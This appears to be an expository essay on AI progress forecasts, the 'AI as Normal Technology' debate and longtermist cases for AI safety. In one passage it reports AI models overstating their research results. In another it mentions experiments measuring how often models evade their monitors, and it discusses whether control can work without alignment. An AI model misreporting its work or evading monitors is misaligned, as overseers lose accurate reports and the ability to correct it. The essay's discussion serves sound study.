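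Differences between the tasks may explain why models can complete 27-hour tasks for METR but fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's tasks have to come with complete instructions, whereas a job in a laboratory often depends on things that colleagues know but haven't written down. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so if they delegate harder ones as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

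*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. This matters because many people had expected human judgement to be a bottleneck, and because better choices of experiment let researchers learn more from scarce chips.

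Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Fable 5's score may understate what Anthropic's technology can do, since Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

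Agents had the most freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of AI use and further funds for computing. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

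The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents also proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' early ideas, but they rejected them after small, badly chosen tests and never returned to look for a new approach. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and identified many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

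Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the study covered only two papers, that the reviewers knew AI had written them, and that some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

The contrast with *TasteVal* may come partly from its newer model, Opus 5.5 rather than Opus 4.8. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months. The tasks also differed. Measuring efficiency in *TasteVal* required results that could be scored, while Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves whether they had found anything worth publishing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on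 tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much this gap will slow AI research. If most progress comes from improving known measures, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard, agents already have many of the skills they need. If progress depends on original ideas, human researchers will still limit its pace. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an intermediate case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most of the work the wider economy needs.

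Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating without additional people or chips if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. This is a rough calculation from poor data, but it fits METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which is far short of runaway acceleration. Because the 9% figure has been rising, Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

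## The view that AI is a normal technology

Even if an AI system designs a good drug in an afternoon, patients still have to wait for trials, regulators and doctors. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases a general account of AI's effects on such delays. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it two weeks after the release of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI improves itself into superintelligence within a few years, and people have compared the two ever since.

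Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI matters, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is the threshold in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. But they deny that AI is like a new species with a will of its own, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they admitted that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it wouldn't have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. Others, including the education writer Audrey Watters in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), dislike the word "normal" for different reasons.

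"AI as Normal Technology" describes today's AI as a tool, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommends that people treat it as one. A government could agree that today's AI is a tool and still prepare for the prediction to be wrong.

### Four stages with four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. The table is based on slides from Narayanan's World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*.

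| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the awkward details of real jobs |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety precautions |
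| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Rapid progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. A model that passes the bar exam has shown an impressive ability, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. A product can also fail after passing its developer's own tests. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal trials, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Even when a product is good, institutions can take a long time to adapt to it. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm in the delay.

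Slow adoption also holds back the earlier stages, because some AI has to learn from real-world use. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers needed data from real roads and could put more cars on them only as the cars became safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute their view. But that also means most of the evidence people follow, such as test scores and time horizons, can't count strongly for or against it, and stronger evidence will take years to arrive.

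### How electricity reached the factory

American manufacturers could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but motors supplied under 5% of factory horsepower around 1900, about half around 1920, and more than 80% by 1930. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after motors became available.

The delay came mainly from the need to reorganize factories, not from bad motors. A factory owner's easiest option was to replace the steam engine with one big electric motor and keep the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the factory working much as before. The larger gains required a motor for each machine and, as the Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains, a redesign of the whole factory. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do that, so much of the change had to wait for new buildings and for managers who knew how to use them.

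In terms of the four stages, the method and the product were ready by the 1880s, early adoption took until the First World War, and adaptation took most of another decade. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its forms, meetings and approvals is at roughly the same stage as the factory owner with one big motor.

Steam was slower still. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its productivity gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. For computers, the delay was about 25 years, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the American productivity boom of the mid-1990s. Three cases with debatable starting dates are weak evidence, but they suggest that the delay has been getting shorter. AI may continue the trend, since a firm can start using it without new wiring or a new building. Narayanan and Kapoor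 accept that companies can now deliver new AI abilities to users almost instantly, but reply that the slow part was always learning to work differently.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence focus on intelligence, when what matters for society is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but they have far more power because they have better tools, more knowledge and larger organisations. They see AI as another tool that adds to human power.

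A model's capability is what it can do when someone tests it, while its power depends on what people connect it to. A bank, for example, could have a model draft a transfer for a clerk to approve or let the same model send the money itself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to keep control of very capable AI through audits, monitoring and restricted permissions, much as they control other complicated systems. They argue that this requires no scientific breakthrough, and that supervising AI will become a large part of most jobs.

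The weak point of this view is its assumption that people will keep adding something to what the machine does. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, objects that if every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in "humans with AI", then by definition AI can never overtake people. It gives chess as a counterexample. For years after computers beat the world champion, the former champion Garry Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Similarly, a bank whose clerk can no longer spot a bad transfer can still refuse transfers, but it has no good basis for deciding which ones to refuse.

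### Resilience as the aim of policy

Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* and make a separate argument about safety. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their economics but not their view of the risks.

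Kapoor and Narayanan want policy to aim at resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For computer security, this means paying people to report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep the most capable models out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most. If restrictions gain only a few months, defenders still have to prepare for attackers who have these models.

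Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent the programs that search for software flaws, which have outperformed unaided experts for years and which anyone can download, yet which have become standard tools of defence. This is good evidence about software, which its makers can update within days, but weaker evidence about pathogens, because nobody can update a population's immune systems that quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Their policy is therefore less of an alternative to restrictions than it first appears, since a government that can't build defences in time may need the extra months that restrictions would provide.

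### Acemoglu's estimate and the data in 2026

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu put numbers on the case for modest economic effects in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. His method was to multiply the share of work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work. He took about 20% of work tasks, weighted by pay, as open to AI and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested savings of 27% on labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. The predicted gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, was

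4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

over the whole decade. He then lowered it to about 0.53%, because the early experiments had used tasks that were easy for AI.

The calculation covers savings on existing tasks but leaves out new products and any acceleration of science, which are the main reasons for expecting AI to matter more than electricity. Acemoglu limited the calculation to ten years on purpose and was sceptical of longer forecasts.

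One of Acemoglu's inputs already looks too low. American workers were using AI for 5.7% of tasks by the end of 2025, according to figures Benjamin Todd used to score forecasts. Replacing 4.6% with 5.7% in Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of 0.82%, more than he expected by 2034. This is what his method would predict, not a measured gain, since people may use AI for a task without saving anything.

Headline adoption figures can overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan points out that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875%, a quarter of the share of hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

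The wider economy showed no upheaval in 2026. In Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, Thompson's evidence was that American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. In November, Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technologies, called the pattern of adoption so far normal and even boring in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026). A few enthusiasts show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful.

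These figures fit the normal-technology view, but so far they are only weak evidence against rival views. Someone studying American output statistics for 1900 would have learned very little about electricity's later effects. People who expect an intelligence explosion expect it to start inside a few AI companies, where it could be well under way before it affected national employment.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

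The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six theses it attributes to the essay. All six objections rest on the expectation that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and come out of it too capable for the essay's assumptions to hold.

**Advanced AI will spread slowly.** The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied cautious institutions, while individuals have already started using chatbots. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Better data could settle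 how deeply doctors rely on AI, but the two sides also disagree about whose adoption matters. The AI Futures Project cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI. Those three groups could adopt AI very quickly even if the average across the economy is slow.

**AI progress has strict speed limits.** Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long development of self-driving cars and the limits on experimenting with people. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the limit is how much data current AI needs, which could improve. One reader objected that teenagers may start with abilities that evolution took millions of years to produce. Researchers can test whether AI is learning from less data by measuring how much real-world practice each new generation needs. But learning from less data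 would not make a five-year drug trial finish sooner.

**Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.** Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers that size is hard to define too, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. This disagreement is about definitions, but Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

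The prediction about forecasting may prove wrong. In May 2026, *AI is not normal technology* cited results from the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI had passed the median member of the public and trailed superforecasters by about 20%, and was projected to match them in mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't refute the prediction, which compares AI with teams of experts using simple software, but clearly beating such teams would. The critique also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time when it could tailor its arguments to the other person. This doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion, because changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

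The view that AI is a normal technology holds that control can be enough without alignment. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is near human level, but compares relying on them later to defending against a national intelligence agency with a good password. Protection against spies also depends on having loyal staff, which suggests that control of AI would need to be combined with alignment. Experiments can measure how often today's models evade their monitors, but they can't fully settle whether control will work on systems much more capable than the people who design the tests.

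**Speculative risks deserve less weight.** Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements ruled it out. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet. The AI Futures Project replies that the difference is only one of degree, since the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. It also points out that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the risk of a coronavirus pandemic because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread as fast outside China. More data might reduce the uncertainty about AI, but the AI Futures Project has the better argument about how to act in the meantime, because not knowing whether a risk is zero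 is no reason to treat it as zero.

"AI as Normal Technology" does not try to plan beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced but still under human control. It gives the example of the start of the industrial revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. The AI Futures Project replies that earlier action would have made antibiotic resistance and climate change easier to handle. Both comparisons are fair. The two sides disagree about how much anyone can usefully do in advance, which has to be judged one measure at a time. They already agree on several measures, including whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting.

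Narayanan and Kapoor didn't answer point by point, because they thought the reply mostly talked past them. The AI Futures Project considers self-improvement decisive, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it secondary because they think an AI system can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project thinks a system that improved itself could remove them, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. This may be their most important disagreement, and there will be little direct evidence about it until such systems exist.

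### The position in November 2026

By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were giving self-improvement more attention. In 2025 they had presented their framework as holding even if AI learned to improve itself, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the link between past and future effects. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

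In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a nonprofit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They described advanced AI as a "transformative general-purpose technology" whose effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on further progress in AI. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to regularly test whether AI can do open-ended research, as an early warning that self-improvement is getting closer.

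Kapoor and colleagues distinguish their view from those of two groups. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a belief they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to make technology fit them. On medicine, the first group predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. On their view, AI would transform society sooner if governments and firms removed the bottlenecks, so the view doesn't imply that slow change is good or inevitable.

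This position is compatible with the claim that AI is humanity's most important technology. AI could take fifty years to transform the economy, about as long as electricity did, and still matter more. The position conflicts more with the version of the safety claim in which the future depends mainly on making AI systems themselves safe. Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as only one of many defences, and think a good future depends at least as much on society's ability to absorb mistakes as on the AI systems.

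### What divides the two camps

Experts who agree about what current AI can do still disagree about where it will lead. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, trace this disagreement to different beliefs about how technology changes history. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to reach AGI and remake society, with "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, regard the transformation as inevitable, while weaker ones think it likely. Strong skeptics think nobody can make useful long-range forecasts of technology, whereas weaker ones make such forecasts but expect slower growth. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay came out three months later, fit neither camp well, since they expect a transformation but deny that technology alone drives it.

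Fisher and Severini identify three questions that divide the camps, and they argue that science can't prove the answer to any of them.

The first question is whether a machine can be intelligent at all, and whether people could recognise it if it were. The philosopher John Searle argued that real understanding depends on biology. If he is right, AI will never understand anything, but this matters less for its effects on society than Fisher and Severini suggest, because a mathematical proof is equally valid whether or not the system that found it understood it. They also report Acemoglu's more practical worry that AI trained on human behaviour won't outperform people where nobody can clearly define a good result. The proofs of 2026 don't settle that worry, because mathematics has an unusually clear test of success.

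The second question is how far back and how far ahead forecasters should look. Kurzweil fits his curve of accelerating progress to events since the Big Bang, whereas Acemoglu forecasts only ten years ahead. Forecasts based on long curves have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have also fitted curves that proved wrong. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%.

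The third question is whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. Fisher and Severini imagine three worlds. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress continues steadily. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and progress keeps accelerating. These worlds correspond roughly to the growth model's three cases, which fall below, at and above the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth.

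Evidence bears on this last question more than Fisher and Severini allow. Several groups now measure how much AI speeds up AI research and whether each improvement makes the next one easier. But nobody can yet measure whether the same will hold for hospitals, courts and construction, so people rely mostly on historical analogies there, and they choose different ones.

Fisher and Severini add that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about. A company or government that is certain a rival will build AGI has a strong reason to build it first, and each one that joins the race gives the others more reason to believe it is coming.

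## The value of the long-term future as a reason for safety

The safety argument assumes that the long-term future could be very valuable. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, even though it kills only slightly more people, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. If he was right, an AI catastrophe that ended humanity would be far worse than the deaths of its victims alone.

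### Bostrom's estimate

Nick Bostrom estimated this value in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, 10^16 more people could live. Lowering the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.999999% is a reduction of one in a hundred million, and a hundred-millionth of 10^16 is 100 million. By this arithmetic, that reduction does as much good as saving 100 million people.

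That was his most cautious figure. His estimate rose to 10^52 lives when he allowed for people who settle other star systems and for minds that run on computers. With numbers that large, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs everything else a government could do.

These figures estimate how many people could live in the future, assuming that their lives would be worth living. Someone can accept them and still doubt that humanity will last long enough for more than a tiny fraction of those people to exist.

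### The case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money and which career a person chooses, the best options do much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to mean roughly everything more than a century away.

Their benchmark for doing good now is distributing insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria, which saves a life for about every $4,000 spent, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways of reducing the risk of catastrophe. Their main estimate of the number of future lives is 10^24, which they consider conservative. They also use 10^18 and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14, which excludes space settlement and digital minds. The table gives the expected number of lives saved or added per $100.

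| Use of the money | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Only AI safety beats bednets in every column, but it has the weakest evidence. Astronomers know roughly how many large asteroids they have found and what the search cost. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% that experts tend to give, and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. The second assumption affects the result as much as the first, and they support it only with their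 own judgement.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that longtermists increasingly rely on the danger from AI to argue that existential risk is high. Doubts about that danger therefore weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

Greaves and MacAskill also have to show that people can predictably affect the far future. The effects of most actions become harder to predict with time, so the near-term effects usually matter most. They reply that the world may soon enter one of several states that would each last an extremely long time. Extinction is one, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Rule by an AI system with fixed goals could be another, because it could copy itself and would never die of old age. So an action that changes which of these states the world enters has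 effects that don't fade.

### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who think extinction risk is high should place less value on reducing it than they usually do.

His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

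*v* × (1 − *r*) + *v* × (1 − *r*)² + … = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that a safety programme removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later risk. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which covers this century and everything expected after it. The gain is therefore

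(*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

The programme's value does not depend on *r*, because a higher risk gives the programme more danger to remove but also means that humanity will probably die out sooner afterwards. If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, the programme raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If *r* is 2% and *f* is still 10%, survival is worth fifty centuries, but the programme raises the chance of it by only 0.2 points, so the gain is again a tenth of a century.

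More generous assumptions make less difference than one might expect. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century gains only five-ninths of a century when the risk is 20%. If the value of centuries grows quadratically, so that the tenth century, counting this one as the first, is worth a hundred times as much as this one, the original programme gains 4.5 centuries. Cubic growth, which might follow if settlers spread through space in all directions, raises this to about 60, but only if the expansion starts soon.

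The result changes much more if the risk falls. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, and raising the chance of survival by two percentage points is worth 20 centuries. Thorstad calls the belief that the risk will fall like this the time of perils hypothesis, after an idea of the astronomer Carl Sagan. The fall has to be steep and come soon for the programme to gain much. The table shows the gain, in centuries' worth of value, if the risk stays at 20% for a while and then drops.

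| Later risk per century | Drop after 1 century | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but who can expect a long and happy life if they survive. That person should make a great effort to stay alive. If the same daily danger lasted a year, almost nothing they did would save them, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time they had left.

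Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives leaves out space and digital minds, but even it assumes a low later risk. At ten billion lives per century, 10^14 lives take 10,000 centuries, which implies an average risk of about 0.01% per century. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, survival would give humanity an expected five more centuries, or 50 billion lives, and $100 of AI safety work would save 0.05 lives instead of 100.

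That is still twice as many as bednets save. A tenth of a century's value is about a billion lives, which is small only compared with figures like Bostrom's. Thorstad's calculation therefore undermines the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else, but not the claim that it is worth doing. He accepts that it could be quite valuable.

### Whether safe AI would lower the later risk

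People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Later technology will presumably be even more powerful, so these people need a reason to expect the risk to fall.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak. One is that humanity might grow wiser, for example by uniting politically. But a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it began to care about everyone, an increase he considers far too small. Colonies on other planets would help against asteroids, but Toby Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century, and a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

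He has more respect for an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reasons that as people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and they spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the danger comes from consumption, as it does with climate change, but the dangers of AI and engineered pathogens come from technology. Some safety technology is itself dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

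Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, breaks the argument that it will into 18 premises. Five concern AI's effect on later risk. Aligned AI would have to be able to prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, and to stop any misaligned AI that somebody built later. It would have to stay aligned indefinitely and out of the hands of people with bad intentions. There would also have to be no unforeseen fatal danger.

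On this argument, making AI safe is valuable because safe AI would make the world safe. The reasoning isn't circular, though it can sound that way, because a system that doesn't turn on people is different from one that protects them from everything else. The prospect of that protection adds to the value of making AI safe, just as a patient facing a risky operation has more reason to want a careful surgeon if the operation will cure a fatal disease. But the surgeon's care is not evidence that the operation works, and an argument that uses "safe" in both senses still has to show that an AI system that doesn't turn on people could protect them.

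A long future also depends on reducing existential risks other than AI. Ord estimated the total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about 7% for everything else. If AI became harmless after this century and the other risks stayed at that level, surviving this century would be worth about 13 centuries rather than 1,000.

AI that obeys its users could even raise the later risk. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it confers, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create, rather than loss of control over it. An AI system that prevented people from creating these technologies might have to monitor laboratories and data centres worldwide. Bernard asks what freedoms people would have to give up, and at what point the loss would become unacceptable.

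The time of perils hypothesis can matter a great deal even if it is probably false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The programme's expected gain is

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.09 centuries

This gain is about twenty times what it would be if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Averaging the two risks first, to about 18%, would hide nearly all of the difference. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

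But the chance can't be too small. Bernard calculates that if all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each is 75% likely, the argument has a 0.56% chance of being right. If each is 50% likely, the chance falls to 0.0004%. In Thorstad's model, a 0.56% chance of the lower risk would roughly double the programme's gain, but a 0.0004% chance would add almost nothing. Bernard warns against taking his figures literally, because the premises are related. For instance, an AI system able to stop pandemics would probably also be good at stopping other AI systems.

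If safe AI is the way out of danger, a world that never builds it also loses most of its future. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues for taking that possibility seriously. The long-term argument for safety therefore also gives longtermists a reason to want advanced AI.

### Ethical objections and replies

Bostrom's arithmetic assumes that it is good to bring more happy people into existence. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. On this view, extinction would be terrible for everyone it killed, but people who were never born would lose nothing.

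Greaves and MacAskill reply, in Southan's (2022) summary, that longtermists can aim to improve the lives of a future population whose size is roughly fixed. A tyranny run by AI might contain as many people as a free society, all of them worse off. This answers someone who only doubts that adding people is good, but a strict person-affecting view is harder to answer. A tyranny would change who met whom and which children were born, so its later subjects would be different people from those who would have lived in freedom, and it would be hard to say that any of them was worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The same reasoning would excuse leaving nuclear waste to poison people five hundred years from now, which is a good reason to doubt the strict view.

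A person could also agree that the far future matters most and still deny any duty to give up a career for it. According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism as a claim about both what would be best and what people ought to do. They argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral rule forbids it. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* examines whether that argument still holds given the non-identity problem.

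Another way to resist the argument from the large number of future people is to discount future benefits, as economists usually do. At 3% a year, one life today counts as much as 2.6 million lives five hundred years from now. Many philosophers reject this because when a person is born doesn't seem to affect how much their life matters. Thorstad points out that a high risk of extinction has a similar effect without treating later people as less important. A risk of 20% per century works like a discount rate of about 0.2% a year, since there may be nobody left to benefit.

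A more practical problem is that people may not know how to improve the far future. Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future decide fewer choices than many longtermists suppose. Very large effects may be extremely improbable, good and bad possibilities may cancel out, and people may not have thought of the best option. Greaves and MacAskill agree that distant effects don't matter much in some decisions. Their argument needs only one option with lasting effects, and if nobody knows of one yet, a society could pay for research or save its money until somebody finds one. The alternatives are uncertain too, because their figure for bednets leaves out whatever bednets do to the far future.

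With AI safety, however, people may not even know whether the effect is good. Nielsen argues that much work on alignment speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots better behaved, but it also made them much more useful and so attracted investment. Funding more research doesn't avoid this problem if the research helps developers build more dangerous systems. A donor needs evidence that the particular project lowers the risk before relying on the huge figures for AI safety.

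Other critics distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast reward. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10^30 happy lives in exchange for your savings, and you think the offer has a one in 10^20 chance of being genuine. The expected benefit is ten billion lives, but paying seems absurd. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism.

Large safety programmes don't depend on gambles with tiny chances of success. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the median estimate in one survey of AI researchers, a programme that lowers it to 4.5% has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A single $100 donation has a tiny chance of making the difference, but so does a vote in an election, and people don't usually think voting is fanatical.

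The objection is stronger against the largest estimates of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill note that even a 0.01% chance of humanity filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, which far outweighs everything else in the calculation. They included the lower estimates partly to meet this concern. People who refuse to base decisions on remote possibilities can ignore space settlement and still find that AI safety does more good than bednets under the other assumptions.

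### The case from present lives

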